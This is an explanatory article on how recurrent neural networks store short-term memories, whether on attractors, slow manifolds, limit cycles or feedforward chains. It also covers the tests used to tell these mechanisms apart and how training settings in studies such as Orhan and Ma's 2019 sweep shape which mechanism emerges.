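# How training choices decide whether recurrent networks hold memories on attractors or in changing activity

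## How a recurrent network can hold a memory across a delay

A recurrent neural network is made of simple units that feed back on one another, so its state at each step depends on its state at the step before. Engineers use these networks for speech, text and other signals that unfold in time. Neuroscientists use them to model brain circuits, often for tasks in which an animal or a person must remember something for a few seconds.

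A recurrent network can hold a memory across a delay in two broad ways. Its activity can settle into a stable state and stay there until the response, or it can keep changing in a way that differs for each remembered item. Two networks that perform a task equally well may hold the memory differently. Much of the difference comes from choices the experimenter made before training, such as the length of the delay, which errors count toward the loss, and the size of the initial weights.

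### The network, the trial and the training

The standard update rule is

r(t) = f(W r(t−1) + W_in u(t) + b)

Here r(t) lists the activity of every unit at step t, and u(t) is the input at that step. The entry in row i and column j of the recurrent weight matrix W is how strongly unit j drives unit i. W_in carries the input to the units, and b is a constant offset for each unit. The function f acts on each unit separately. It is often tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The readout weights W_out, which stay the same throughout a trial, turn activity into output: y(t) = W_out r(t).

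Many neuroscience papers use a continuous-time version of the rule, τ dr/dt = −r + f(W r + W_in u + b). Each unit then has a short memory of its own, because its activity decays over a time of about τ. The mechanisms below also apply to this version.

*Dynamically changing neuronal activity supporting working memory for predictable and unpredictable durations* describes the typical delayed-response trial, in which a stimulus appears briefly and, after a delay of several seconds, the subject gives a response that depends on the stimulus. In a version for a network, the input might signal "left" or "right" for five steps, then stay at zero for a delay of 100 steps. A go signal then arrives, and the network should output +1 for left and −1 for right.

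During the delay, the weights do not change and the input is the same on every trial. A readout can therefore distinguish left trials from right trials only if the state r(t) differs between them at the end of the delay. The state can stay constant or keep changing during the delay, as long as that difference is present at the end.

Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Usually it is the squared difference between output and target, summed over the steps the experimenter has decided to count. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

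W ← W − η ∂L/∂W

The program repeats this over many batches of trials. The search starts from the initial weights, which are usually random numbers of a chosen size. The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the weights. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, for instance a small multiple of the summed squares of the weights or of the activity. Noise here means random numbers added to the units at every step, so the network has to perform despite them.

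### One unit that feeds itself

Suppose a single unit has no offset and drives itself with weight w, and f leaves its input unchanged. If a stimulus sets the unit's activity to 1, the activity t steps later is wᵗ, so it stays at 1 only if w is exactly 1. With w = 0.98, the unit keeps 98% of its activity at each step, but only about 13% is left after 100 steps. With w = 0.9, almost nothing is left after 100 steps, and with w = 1.02, the activity has grown more than sevenfold.

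*An oscillatory mechanism for multi-level storage in short-term memory* gives the same condition in continuous time. A unit's activity holds steady only if the drive it feeds back to itself cancels its decay.

The multiplication also affects learning. To correct an early weight, gradient descent traces an error at the response back through the delay, and in this unit each step multiplies the error signal by w. At w = 0.9, almost none of the signal reaches the stimulus. A network whose initial weights let activity die quickly therefore starts training with little error signal for learning a longer memory.

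A curved f removes the need to tune w exactly, but the network then keeps only the sign of its starting activity. With f = tanh and w = 2, activity that starts at 0.1 climbs to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and settles near 0.96. Activity that starts at −0.1 settles near −0.96. Both values are fixed points, states that the dynamics leave unchanged. They are also attractors, because the network returns to them after a small disturbance. Near 0.96, a disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size in one step. Small errors in w only shift the fixed points slightly.

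This unit can store left or right indefinitely, but not how strong the stimulus was, because starts at 0.1 and 0.7 end in the same state. Discrete fixed points suit a memory with a few separate values, and a network needs one fixed point for each value. The stimulus also has to be strong enough to push the state towards the correct fixed point. In the circuit that *An oscillatory mechanism for multi-level storage in short-term memory* analyses, a weak stimulus produces too little feedback to overcome the decay, so the firing rate falls back to its baseline.

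### Lines, rings and slow regions

A graded memory, such as an angle or a position, needs a continuum of resting states. A network of two units has one if each unit's next activity is the average of both units' current activities. The state (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.5) after one step and then stays there. A stimulus twice as strong starts the network at (1.6, 0.4), and it settles at (1, 1). Every state with equal activity in both units is a fixed point, and these fixed points form a line.

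Researchers usually describe such a network using the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of W. An eigenvector is a pattern of activity that W only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the two-unit example, the pattern (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1, so it persists, while (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0 and vanishes in one step. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) describe the classic linear version as having symmetric weights, with one eigenvalue tuned to exactly 1 and all others below it.

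A line attractor, the simplest kind of continuous attractor, is a line of fixed points that attracts nearby activity. In *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, Seung (1996) interpreted persistent activity in the brainstem and cerebellar circuit that holds horizontal eye position as a line attractor, with one fixed point for each position of the eyes. He argued that learning could tune the circuit's positive feedback precisely enough to produce this line. For a quantity that wraps round, such as a direction, the line closes into a ring.

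A continuous attractor corrects only some errors. If noise pushes the two units apart, the next step brings them back together. But if noise raises both by the same amount, the state moves to a neighbouring fixed point and stays there, so the stored value drifts over time. With random noise of typical size 0.01 at each step, the value will have drifted by about 0.1 after 100 steps.

A network rarely needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 to do well in training. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, 90% of the activity remains after a 100-step delay, which is easily enough for a readout to use. After 1,000 steps, 37% remains. A region where activity keeps changing this slowly is called a slow-point manifold. It can look like a continuous attractor over the delays used in training, and the difference may show only when someone runs the network for much longer.

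### Loops

A network's activity can keep changing while it stays on an attractor. For example, the joint state of two units might move around a circle by 30 degrees per step, returning to its starting point after 12 steps. If the dynamics also draw nearby states back onto the circle, the circle is an attractor called a limit cycle.

A network could start left trials at one side of the circle and right trials at the opposite side. The two states then stay half a turn apart for the whole delay, so the memory survives even though no unit's activity is constant. However, a readout that takes the first unit's activity works only if the response comes at a known moment, because that activity is +1 for left and −1 for right at the start, zero for both three steps later, and the wrong sign for both three steps after that. A network can avoid this problem by keeping a separate loop for each item,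 as long as some combination of the units' activity differs between the loops all the way round.

Limit cycles show that "attractor" and "changing activity" are not strict opposites.

### Chains

A network can also hold a memory without any attractor other than the silent state to which all activity eventually returns. One example is a row of five units in which each unit excites the next with weight 1 and the first receives a pulse.

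| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chain carries the pulse for only as many steps as it has units. This activity is purely sequential, and it is also a case of dynamic coding, because a decoder fitted at step 2 relies on unit 2, which is no longer active at step 4. Fitting a decoder at one time and testing it at others is called cross-temporal decoding. Yet a fixed readout that adds up the five units gives a constant output for as long as the pulse lasts. The height of the pulse can carry a graded value, and if a second pulse enters while the first is still travelling, the sum gives the running total.

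All the eigenvalues of this network are zero, because applying W to an eigenvector five times multiplies it by the eigenvalue five times, and five applications of W empty the chain whatever it contained. Someone who looked only at the eigenvalues would wrongly conclude that the network loses everything in one step.

That conclusion would hold for a normal matrix, one for which WWᵀ = WᵀW. The eigenvectors of a normal matrix are at right angles to one another, so the total activity cannot outlast what the largest eigenvalue allows. The chain's weight matrix is non-normal, so activity can travel, or even grow, before it decays. With weights of 1.2 instead of 1, the pulse more than doubles by the time it reaches the fifth unit, but it still disappears afterward.

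Earlier work had suggested that persistent activity needs positive feedback. Goldman's *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) showed that a purely feedforward mechanism, in which activity passes through a chain of network states, can also sustain it. This made the mechanism a serious alternative to the attractor account of short-term memory. Goldman could tune such networks to integrate their input perfectly, or to reproduce time-varying firing patterns that feedback-based attractor models do not easily produce.

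The links of the chain are network states, so they need not be single units. For example, a network might have two units whose activity is measured relative to a baseline. The first excites both itself and the second with weight ½, and the second inhibits both with weight ½. Every possible connection is present, so the wiring is fully recurrent. But the pattern (1, −1) turns into (1, 1), which turns into (0, 0), so the network works as a chain of two links, each of them a pattern across both units. Goldman found this form of storage in recurrent networks as well as in those with feedforward wiring. A functional chain may therefore not look like a sequence at the level of units. In this example, the first unit has the same activity at both steps. The sequentiality index, which scores how brief and how evenly spread the units' activity is, could miss such a chain.

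A continuous attractor of two units can hold a value for any length of time if it is tuned correctly. A chain can hold a signal only for a limited time, which Qian and colleagues put at roughly the number of units times the time constant of one unit, but within that limit it can hold much more about the past. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) defines J(k) as the information in the current state about a signal that entered k steps earlier, and sums it over all k. For a chain, with or without some feedback, this total grows in proportion to the number of units. It does not grow this way for the normal networks in the same comparison. A chain can hold more because signals from different moments sit in different units, whereas a line attractor adds them all into one number.

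Although Qian and colleagues also call chains more robust than line attractors to errors in the weights, a chain can lose nearly as much of its signal as the single unit above. If every weight in a chain of 100 units is 0.98, the pulse reaches the last unit at about 14% of its original height. But each unit in the chain is active at a known time, so a fixed readout can undo the loss by giving more weight to late units. Weights slightly above 1 also cannot make activity grow without end, because the pulse leaves the chain.

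### The dispute over delay activity

Recordings supported both mechanisms. *Working Memory in the Service of Executive Control Functions* describes the classic experiment, in which Fuster and Alexander trained monkeys to remember a visual cue. A significant number of cells in the prefrontal cortex and the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus increased their firing and sustained it through the delay. The natural model for this was an attractor. In the prefrontal cortex of rodents, however, researchers have seldom found persistent activity and have instead found neurons that fire one after another, as *Dynamically changing neuronal activity supporting working memory for predictable and unpredictable durations* points out.

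In August 2018 the *Journal of Neuroscience* published two papers on the question. In *Persistent Spiking Activity Underlies Working Memory*, Constantinidis, Funahashi and colleagues (2018) defended the older view. They relied heavily on a task in which a monkey sees a brief spot at one of eight locations and, after a delay, moves its eyes to where the spot was. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, about 30% of neurons fire persistently during the delay, and their firing is weaker on trials that end in an error. The drift in their activity also matches the animal's mistakes. When the eyes land clockwise of the true location, the activity late in the delay has also shifted clockwise. A ring attractor with noise should produce this pattern, and Constantinidis and colleagues point out that models in which delay activity gradually decays do not predict it.

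Lundqvist, Herman and Miller (2018), in *Working Memory*, objected that nearly all of this evidence comes from averages over time and trials. They argued that on single trials, activity often comes in sparse, brief bursts, and that in more complex tasks the neural code changes during the trial. If the bursts came at different moments on different trials, the average over many trials would look smooth. In a reply printed with the paper by Constantinidis and colleagues, Lundqvist described a set of recordings that had seemed to show persistent activity when his colleagues averaged it, but sparse activity when they later analysed the trials singly.

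Constantinidis and colleagues answered that if bursts fell at random moments, spike counts should vary more from trial to trial during the delay than before the stimulus, and measurements do not show this. Lundqvist replied that the bursts are random before the stimulus and that the task shapes them afterwards, so variability should fall. The measurements are consistent with both accounts, so they do not favor either. The objection about averaging is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to the drift result, which compares averages over two halves of the trials.

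The two sides were closer than the titles suggest, since both hold that spikes during the delay matter. An argument for bursts does not establish that neurons fire in a chain, because the same neurons can burst repeatedly without any order. Constantinidis and colleagues count a neuron as persistent if its firing distinguishes the remembered item throughout the delay, even if its rate ramps up or down, and they exclude neurons that are active only briefly. A population with changing rates can still hold a stable code. If one unit's rate rises by the amount that another's falls, their sum stays constant, and a fixed readout can use that sum.

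Later work has continued to raise both concerns. In *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), including Constantinidis, decoded the remembered item less accurately from neurons recorded together than from artificial populations assembled from different trials. They concluded that distributed, asynchronous activity maintains the memory, with widespread fluctuations in how faithfully it does so. In *Reevaluating the Role of Persistent Neural Activity in Short-Term Memory*, Masse, Rosen and Freedman (2020) reviewed evidence that short-term changes in synapses may also hold information while the neurons are silent. A network that follows the update rule above cannot use this mechanism, because its weights stay fixed within a trial. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) still present stable attractor states and sequences that span the delay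 as the two classic models.

Recordings from a small part of a circuit may not be enough to tell whether it holds a memory on an attractor or in changing activity. Qian and colleagues built a line attractor and a chain that could both solve the same integration task, then fitted a standard model to the activity of 5% of the neurons in each. The fits were excellent, but both fitted models were line attractors. The model fitted to the chain had a slow direction that the chain itself did not have.

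Researchers can inspect every unit and weight in an artificial network. Seung and Goldman each built the mechanism they wanted to study into the weights. In 2019, Orhan and Ma instead trained networks on memory tasks and examined which mechanism the training produced.

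## Measuring which kind of memory a network has learned

Orhan and Ma gave each trained network a score, the sequentiality index (SI), which depends only on when and how strongly its units fire. Other researchers fit decoders to the activity, search the network's equations for fixed points, or let the network run past the normal end of the trial. These tests measure different properties, so the same network can look like an attractor on one test and a sequence on another.

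### The sequentiality index

The SI is the sum of two terms:

SI = −Σ_b p_b ln p_b + (1/N) Σ_i ln(near_i / far_i)

The first term is the entropy of the units' peak times, the moments at which each unit is most active. It equals the sum of −p_b ln p_b over 20 bins of the trial, where p_b is the share of units that peak in bin b. The entropy is higher when the peaks cover the trial more evenly. It is 0 if every unit peaks in the same bin, ln 2 (about 0.7) if half peak in the first bin and half in the last, and at most ln 20 (about 3.0), when all 20 bins have equal numbers of peaks.

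The second term measures how brief each unit's activity is. For unit i, near_i is its average activity in a short window around its peak, and far_i is its average activity in the rest of the trial. A unit that fires at a constant rate has a ratio near_i/far_i of 1 and contributes ln 1 = 0. A unit that is ten times as active near its peak as elsewhere contributes about 2.3. The program averages these logarithms over all N units.

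Orhan and Ma also give scores for idealised patterns of activity:

| Pattern | SI |
|---|---|
| Sequence | 5.84 |
| Periodic | 4.16 |
| Chaotic | 3.20 |
| Nearly persistent | 3.04 |
| Ramping | 1.67 |

The sequence scores highest because both of its terms are high. The first term contributes at most 3.0 to its score of 5.84, so the second contributes at least 2.84. A value of 2.84 corresponds to units that are typically about 17 times as active near their peaks as elsewhere.

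Nearly persistent activity still scores 3.04, almost all of it from the first term. When a unit's rate is almost constant, tiny fluctuations determine when it peaks, so the peaks of many units scatter over the whole trial. This brings the first term close to its maximum even though the units aren't firing in sequence.

Chaotic activity scores only 0.16 higher than nearly persistent activity, although the dynamics are very different. In a chaotic network, activity never repeats or settles, and a tiny difference between two starting states grows until the states no longer resemble each other. A nearly persistent network may be at a fixed point, where small disturbances die out. Either network could score 3.1, so the SI cannot show that an attractor exists.

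A higher score also does not always mean that activity changes more. Ramping units change their rates throughout the delay but score lowest, because their peaks cluster at its start and end.

The SI also does not measure what the network remembers. Suppose 20 units fire one after another in exactly the same way on every trial, while another unit stores left or right at one of two fixed points. The 20 units would make the SI high, but they would only track time and carry no information about the stimulus. The memory would be held on an attractor.

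### Cross-temporal decoding

A decoder is a rule for guessing the remembered item from the network's activity. One simple version, the nearest-centroid decoder, averages the activity at step 20 separately over many left trials and many right trials. It then assigns a new trial to whichever average is closer.

To see whether the code changes, a researcher fits this decoder at step 20 and tests it on new trials at every step of the delay, then does the same with a new decoder fitted at step 21, and so on. The resulting accuracies form a grid, with fitting times along one side and testing times along the other. The code is stable if accuracy is high across the whole grid, and dynamic if accuracy is high only near the diagonal, where the two times are close.

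Many codes fall between stable and dynamic. *Static and dynamic coding in distinct cell types during associative learning* measures how much lower accuracy is off the diagonal than on it, and treats the result as a continuum.

The grid can reveal changes that a single average would hide. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* (Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues, 2018) found that the code in monkeys settled into a stable state during the delay, but its tuning was reversed from the cue period. A decoder fitted during the cue would tend to pick the wrong location during the delay, even though the neurons still encoded the right one.

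A code can also change while the relations between items stay the same. In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) recorded from four monkeys in three versions of a task in which the animal moves its eyes to a remembered location. They found dynamic coding while the animals took in the stimulus, encoded it and made the response. However, the code's geometry remained stable throughout, so the patterns for different locations stayed as similar to one another as before.

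Decoding accuracy can mislead in an artificial network, which may have no noise. Suppose a left trial starts the single unit with w = 0.9 from the previous section at 1, and a right trial starts it at −1. After 100 steps, its activity is about 0.00003 or −0.00003. A decoder fitted at the first step still classifies every trial correctly, because the sign has not changed. The grid would show a perfectly stable code for a memory that even slight noise would erase. Researchers can avoid this mistake by adding a realistic amount of noise before they fit and test the decoders.

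Low accuracy away from the diagonal can also mislead. Each decoder in the grid uses whatever distinguishes the items at one moment, so the grid can miss a readout that would work at every moment, such as the sum of the units in the five-unit chain.

### A stable readout of changing activity

In *Neuronal Circuits Underlying Persistent Representations Despite Time Varying Activity*, Druckmann and Chklovskii (2012) worked out when a fixed readout stays constant while the activity underneath it changes. The output is W_out r(t), so it stays the same from one step to the next if

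W_out [r(t+1) − r(t)] = 0

The changes in activity that satisfy this equation make up the null space of the readout. For instance, equal and opposite changes in two units are in the null space of a readout that adds their activity. This compensation requires redundancy, because if each unit had its own separate output, no other unit could make up for a change in its activity.

For a linear network, Druckmann and Chklovskii derived a condition on the weights that guarantees compensation whatever the activity:

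W_out W = W_out

To meet the condition, each unit's outgoing weights, multiplied by the readout weights of the units they reach, must add up to that unit's own readout weight. If the readout sums all the units, each unit's outgoing weights must add up to 1.

A ring of three units satisfies this condition if each unit keeps 20% of its activity and passes 80% to the next:

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
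|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

At first the peak moves from unit to unit, as it would in a sequence, but then the activity evens out and stops changing. A stimulus twice as strong would leave every unit at 0.67, so the resting states form a line, and the network holds the value on a continuous attractor. The five-unit chain also produces a constant sum while its activity moves, but its only attractor is silence. A stable readout during the delay is therefore not enough to tell which of these mechanisms produced it.

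Druckmann and Chklovskii's network for a two-dimensional stimulus changed for much longer. Its activity varied in complex ways for more than 30 times the time constant of a single neuron, while the stimulus that the readout recovered stayed perfectly constant. Two of the network's eigenvalues were exactly 1, one for each dimension of the stimulus.

Recordings from monkeys show a similar combination. *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics* (Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues, 2016) analysed 645 prefrontal neurons from a task in which monkeys remembered a location and 479 from one in which they remembered the frequency of a vibration on a finger, both with a three-second delay. Activity changed so much that the pattern late in the delay was no more similar to the pattern early in the delay than to the pattern before the stimulus.

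Murray and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over the whole delay and found the directions along which these averages differed most between stimuli. They used two directions for location and one for vibration. Within the subspace formed by these directions, activity for different stimuli stayed apart and changed little during the delay, even though the method did not use the timing of the activity or look for directions that stayed constant.

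They then compared this stable subspace with one fitted separately at each moment. During the delay, decoders based on either subspace were about equally accurate. When the researchers applied a subspace fitted at one moment to activity at another, it captured less of the difference between stimuli as the gap widened, and for gaps of more than half a second it captured less than the stable subspace did. Someone looking only at a cross-temporal grid would have seen the decline and could have concluded that no lasting code existed.

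The analysis combined neurons from different recordings and averaged over trials, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge could hide oscillations that are not locked to the timing of the task. The analysis shows that a stable readout of the averaged activity was possible, but not what kept it stable. Three earlier circuit models failed to reproduce the main features of the recordings, but a simple network with an attractor in the stable subspace did.

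Steady firing, a stable code and an attractor thus need not occur together. The ring of three has a stable code and an attractor, but its firing is not steady at first. The chain has a stable code, but it has neither steady firing nor an attractor that holds the memory. A feedforward chain such as Goldman's can also produce steady firing without such an attractor. If a long chain feeds one further unit, that unit can fire at a constant rate while the pulse travels, so a recording from that unit alone would look like persistent activity. The code may also change early in the delay before activity settles on an attractor. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* links this pattern to efficient loading of the stimulus.

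### Searching for fixed points

With an artificial network, a researcher can look for attractors directly in the equations. The usual method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. It begins with a measure of how fast the network would move from any given state x:

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

In a continuous-time network, F(x) is the rate at which the state changes. In a network that updates in steps, it is the difference between the next state and the current one. In both cases, q is zero only at a fixed point.

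The search has four steps:

1. Run the network on its task and save many of the states it passes through.
2. Set the input to its value during the delay, which is often zero.
3. From each saved state, adjust x a little at a time so that q falls, and stop when it falls no further. The weights stay the same throughout.
4. At each point found, calculate how the network would respond to a small disturbance.

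The fourth step uses the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. In a network that updates in discrete time steps, the entry in row i and column j gives the effect of a tiny change in unit j on the next activity of unit i, and the fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. In a continuous-time network, the entry gives the effect on unit i's rate of change, and the fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

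For the self-exciting unit with w = 2 and f = tanh, the search finds a fixed point that simulation misses. Running the unit forward from ordinary starting values leads to 0.96 or −0.96. But 0 is also a fixed point, since tanh(0) = 0, and it marks the border between left and right. The slope there is 2, so any small disturbance doubles at the next step and the unit moves away. Lowering q from a start at 0.1 leads to this point.

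Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits. Brief pulses arrived on three inputs at random times, and each of three outputs had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input. This required eight memories. They ran 600 searches and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, which draw activity in from every other direction and send it away along that one. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

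To find out whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of a pulse that normally switched one memory to another. As they increased it from 0 towards 1, the state came closer and closer to a saddle before it crossed to the new memory. This was stronger evidence than the saddle's location alone, because it showed how the network behaved near it.

A second network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. An exact solution would be a plane of fixed points, with one dimension for each stored value. Training instead produced a plane of slow points with only two true fixed points. The slow points behaved like fixed points over a normal trial of about 30 seconds, but when the researchers ran the network from these points for 1,000 seconds, the state drifted along the plane.

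The result of a search therefore depends partly on how slow a point must be to count, because a slow-point manifold can pass a loose threshold and fail a stricter one. For the averaging network, Sussillo and Barak plotted points with q up to 10⁻⁴, a speed of up to about 0.014 per unit of time. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses the same approach but accepts a fixed point only if the squared distance moved in one step is below 10⁻¹⁰. This means the network's state moves less than 0.00001 in that step, or less than 0.01 over 1,000 steps if its speed does not change.

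The number of starting points matters too, because a search can end in a local minimum, where q cannot fall any further nearby but is still above zero. Such a minimum can be useful in itself. Sometimes a small change in the weights removes a fixed point but leaves activity slow where it used to be, and Sussillo and Barak call this a ghost. Researchers differ widely in how many starts they use:

- *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* uses six for each rhythm it studies, all close to the average activity.
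- *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) uses 500 states from test trials.
- *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses 10,000.

None of these numbers guarantees that the search finds every fixed point.

Even a complete list of fixed points would not show whether the network stores its memory at them. Sussillo and Barak trained another network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input to select the frequency. They found a fixed point in the middle of each loop of activity. The dynamics near that point predicted the frequency well, but the network's activity circled far away from it. *Kinetic energy in random recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that in networks with random weights, the fixed points and the activity occupy separate shells of the space of possible states. Training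 could change this arrangement, so a researcher should check how close a trained network's activity comes to its fixed points.

A search can also miss a memory. In the five-unit chain, it would find only the silent state. A limit cycle may have no slow point along it.

### Running past the end of the trial

The simplest way to see where a network's activity is heading is to run the network far past the usual end of the delay, withholding the go signal and keeping the input unchanged. Mechanisms that look alike within the trial, such as a continuous attractor and a slow-point manifold, may become distinguishable only in this longer run.

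Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, applied this test on a large scale, training thousands of networks on a task with two stimuli, each followed by a short delay. The stimuli were noisy two-dimensional signals derived from images of handwritten digits. The network then had to report the sum of the two digits, which was one of three possible values.

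The training method differed from the gradient descent described earlier. Each network had random recurrent weights that stayed fixed. Training changed only the readout weights, but this also changed the network's dynamics because the outputs fed back into it. Errors counted only during the two delays and the response. During the delays, the target was a constant output that represented the stimulus.

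Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped each network at the end of the first delay and ran it on without input for ten times the length of a trial. They sorted 1,524 networks by what happened next:

| Mechanism | Networks | Share | What happened after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | 46% | Activity stayed at a fixed point that stored the stimulus |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 | 35% | Activity moved away and settled at a fixed point that did not store it |
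| Limit cycle | 182 | 12% | Activity settled into a loop |
| Mixed | 105 | 7% | Activity ended at a fixed point or in a loop, depending on the stimulus |

Both of the largest groups had stable fixed points. During the delay, activity stayed roughly constant (tonic) in the direct group, while units in the indirect group rose and fell at different times (phasic). In the indirect networks, the state moved along a slow-point manifold towards a single fixed point, and the readout could recover the stimulus along the way. Units that peaked at similar times were also more strongly connected to each other, which suggests a chain within the recurrent wiring.

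In the indirect group, activity came to rest at the same fixed point whatever the stimulus had been, and by then the network no longer held the stimulus in memory. A researcher who checked only whether activity came to rest could wrongly conclude that this attractor held the memory. The test has to compare trials with different stimuli and measure whether their states remain apart.

The limit cycles require the same caution. Ghazizadeh and Ching concluded that the oscillation shaped the surrounding dynamics so that slow-point manifolds could store the stimulus for a while, but that the oscillation did not store it.

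Tests with longer delays confirmed the difference. The direct networks still performed correctly when the delay was five times its normal length. The indirect networks tolerated delays up to twice the normal length, but their performance gradually fell beyond that.

Noise in the first stimulus had the opposite effect. The indirect and limit-cycle networks tolerated it well, while the direct networks failed at modest noise levels. The noise arrived while the network was still taking in the stimulus, so it could push the state into the region that leads to the wrong fixed point, where the network then stably held the wrong memory. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that attractors correct errors, because the experiment did not test direct networks with noise during the delay, after they had reached the correct fixed point.

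The proportions in the table depend on the mix of initial weights Ghazizadeh and Ching used, and a different mix would have changed them, so they are not the natural frequencies of these mechanisms. Strong random feedback weights at the start of training tended to produce direct fixed points, while weak ones produced only indirect fixed points and limit cycles. Ghazizadeh and Ching also required a constant readout during the delay, so their results do not establish whether a stable code would have emerged without that requirement. The results do show that networks trained to produce the same stable readout can hold the memory in different ways.

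Running a network for longer also does not prove that it has reached an attractor. If each unit in the ring of three passed on all of its activity and kept none, a pulse would circle forever. But a small disturbance would circle with it and never die away, so the loop would not be a limit cycle. To test for an attractor, a researcher has to disturb the state slightly and see whether the network returns to the same pattern of activity.

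### What each test can and cannot establish

| Test | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sequentiality index | Whether units fire briefly and their peaks cover the trial | Whether an attractor exists, or whether the activity carries the memory |
| Cross-temporal decoding | Whether a decoder from one moment works at another | Whether a different fixed readout would work throughout, or how long the memory would last after the delay |
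| One readout for the whole delay | Whether a stable code exists despite changing activity | Whether a continuous attractor, a slow-point manifold or a chain produces it |
| Search for fixed points | Where some fixed and slow points lie, and whether activity near them returns after a small disturbance | Whether the search found them all, or whether the network stores its memory there |
| Running past the end of the trial | Whether states for different items stay apart, and whether they come to rest, loop or fade | Whether the final state is an attractor, unless the researcher also disturbs it |

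## The 2019 sweep over tasks and network settings

By 2019, experiments had found both persistent and sequential activity, but it was unclear what led a circuit to use one or the other. In *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*, Orhan and Ma trained thousands of networks on short-term memory tasks and computed the sequentiality index (SI) of each one. They treated nearly persistent and sequential activity as parts of one spectrum, and asked which features of the task and the network affected where a trained network fell on it.

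### The networks and their settings

Each network had 500 rectified-linear units, which output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise. While its activity is positive, such a unit behaves like the linear unit described earlier, so on its own it cannot have two stable values, one positive and one negative, as a tanh unit can. A network of these units can still have discrete attractors, but they must come from the connections between units. For example, if a constant offset drives two units that strongly inhibit each other, the more active one can silence the other and stay active.

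Orhan and Ma used six task variants that all required the network to remember something across a delay. The tasks included estimating a remembered value, detecting whether a stimulus had changed, and choosing left or right based on an earlier cue. The standard delay lasted 1,000 ms. The loss depended on the network's output, and they did not specify when any recurrent unit should be active.

They varied three settings:

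- The initial self-weight is how strongly each unit drives itself before training.
- The initial coupling is the typical size of the random weights between different units before training.
- The weight penalty is how much large weights add to the loss.

With no coupling, the untrained network is 500 separate units, each losing its activity at a rate set by its self-weight. Coupling lets activity pass between them. The random weights between two units usually differ in each direction, so the weight matrix is almost always non-normal, like that of a chain.

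The 800 combinations of these settings and six task variants gave 4,800 conditions. Orhan and Ma analysed the 2,905 (about 61%) in which the network performed well enough. The learning rate and the length of the delay were not among the three settings, but a large-scale sweep in 2025 examined them.

### Effects on the sequentiality index

| Factor | Effect on SI | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Average score differed between tasks | 0.20 |
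| Initial coupling | Score rose with coupling, with a slope of 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Initial self-weight | No significant effect | – |
| Weight penalty | Very small effect | 0.002 |
| Weight penalty, in networks of clipped units | Larger effect | 0.13 |

R² is the share of the variation in SI that a factor accounts for. The task had the largest share, at 20%. Predicting each network's SI from the average for its task would give errors about 11% smaller than always guessing the overall average. Using only the initial coupling would make the errors about 4% smaller.

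The slope for coupling means that a 0.1 increase raises the predicted SI by 0.12. Orhan and Ma's idealised sequence scores 2.80 more than their idealised nearly persistent pattern, so a small change in coupling would not turn one pattern into the other. But the effect shows that the random initial weights can influence the solution that training finds. Non-normality is a plausible reason, because a strongly coupled network already passes activity between its units and gradient descent may only need to adjust this flow.

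More surprisingly, the initial self-weight had no significant effect, even though it determines how long a single unit retains information. But training can change the self-weights, and it can build longer memories from the connections between units. Either would weaken the link between a unit's initial memory and the network's final activity.

The result for the weight penalty shows that a statistically significant effect can be tiny in a study of this size. With 2,905 conditions, an R² of 0.002 in a simple regression gives a t-value of about 2.4, which passes the usual 5% test. But knowing the penalty barely helps predict how sequential a given network will be.

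This changed when Orhan and Ma used clipped units, whose activity cannot rise above a fixed ceiling. The penalty then accounted for 13% of the variation, more than initial coupling did in the main experiment. How much a training choice matters can therefore depend on the type of unit, and the main results may not carry over to other networks.

Orhan and Ma could not include tanh networks in the comparison because they were unable to train them. Other researchers have trained tanh networks on memory tasks, so the failure probably came from this combination of tasks, initial weights and training method. The omission still leaves a gap in the evidence, because even a single tanh unit can have two attractors, and networks of them might therefore develop discrete attractors more easily.

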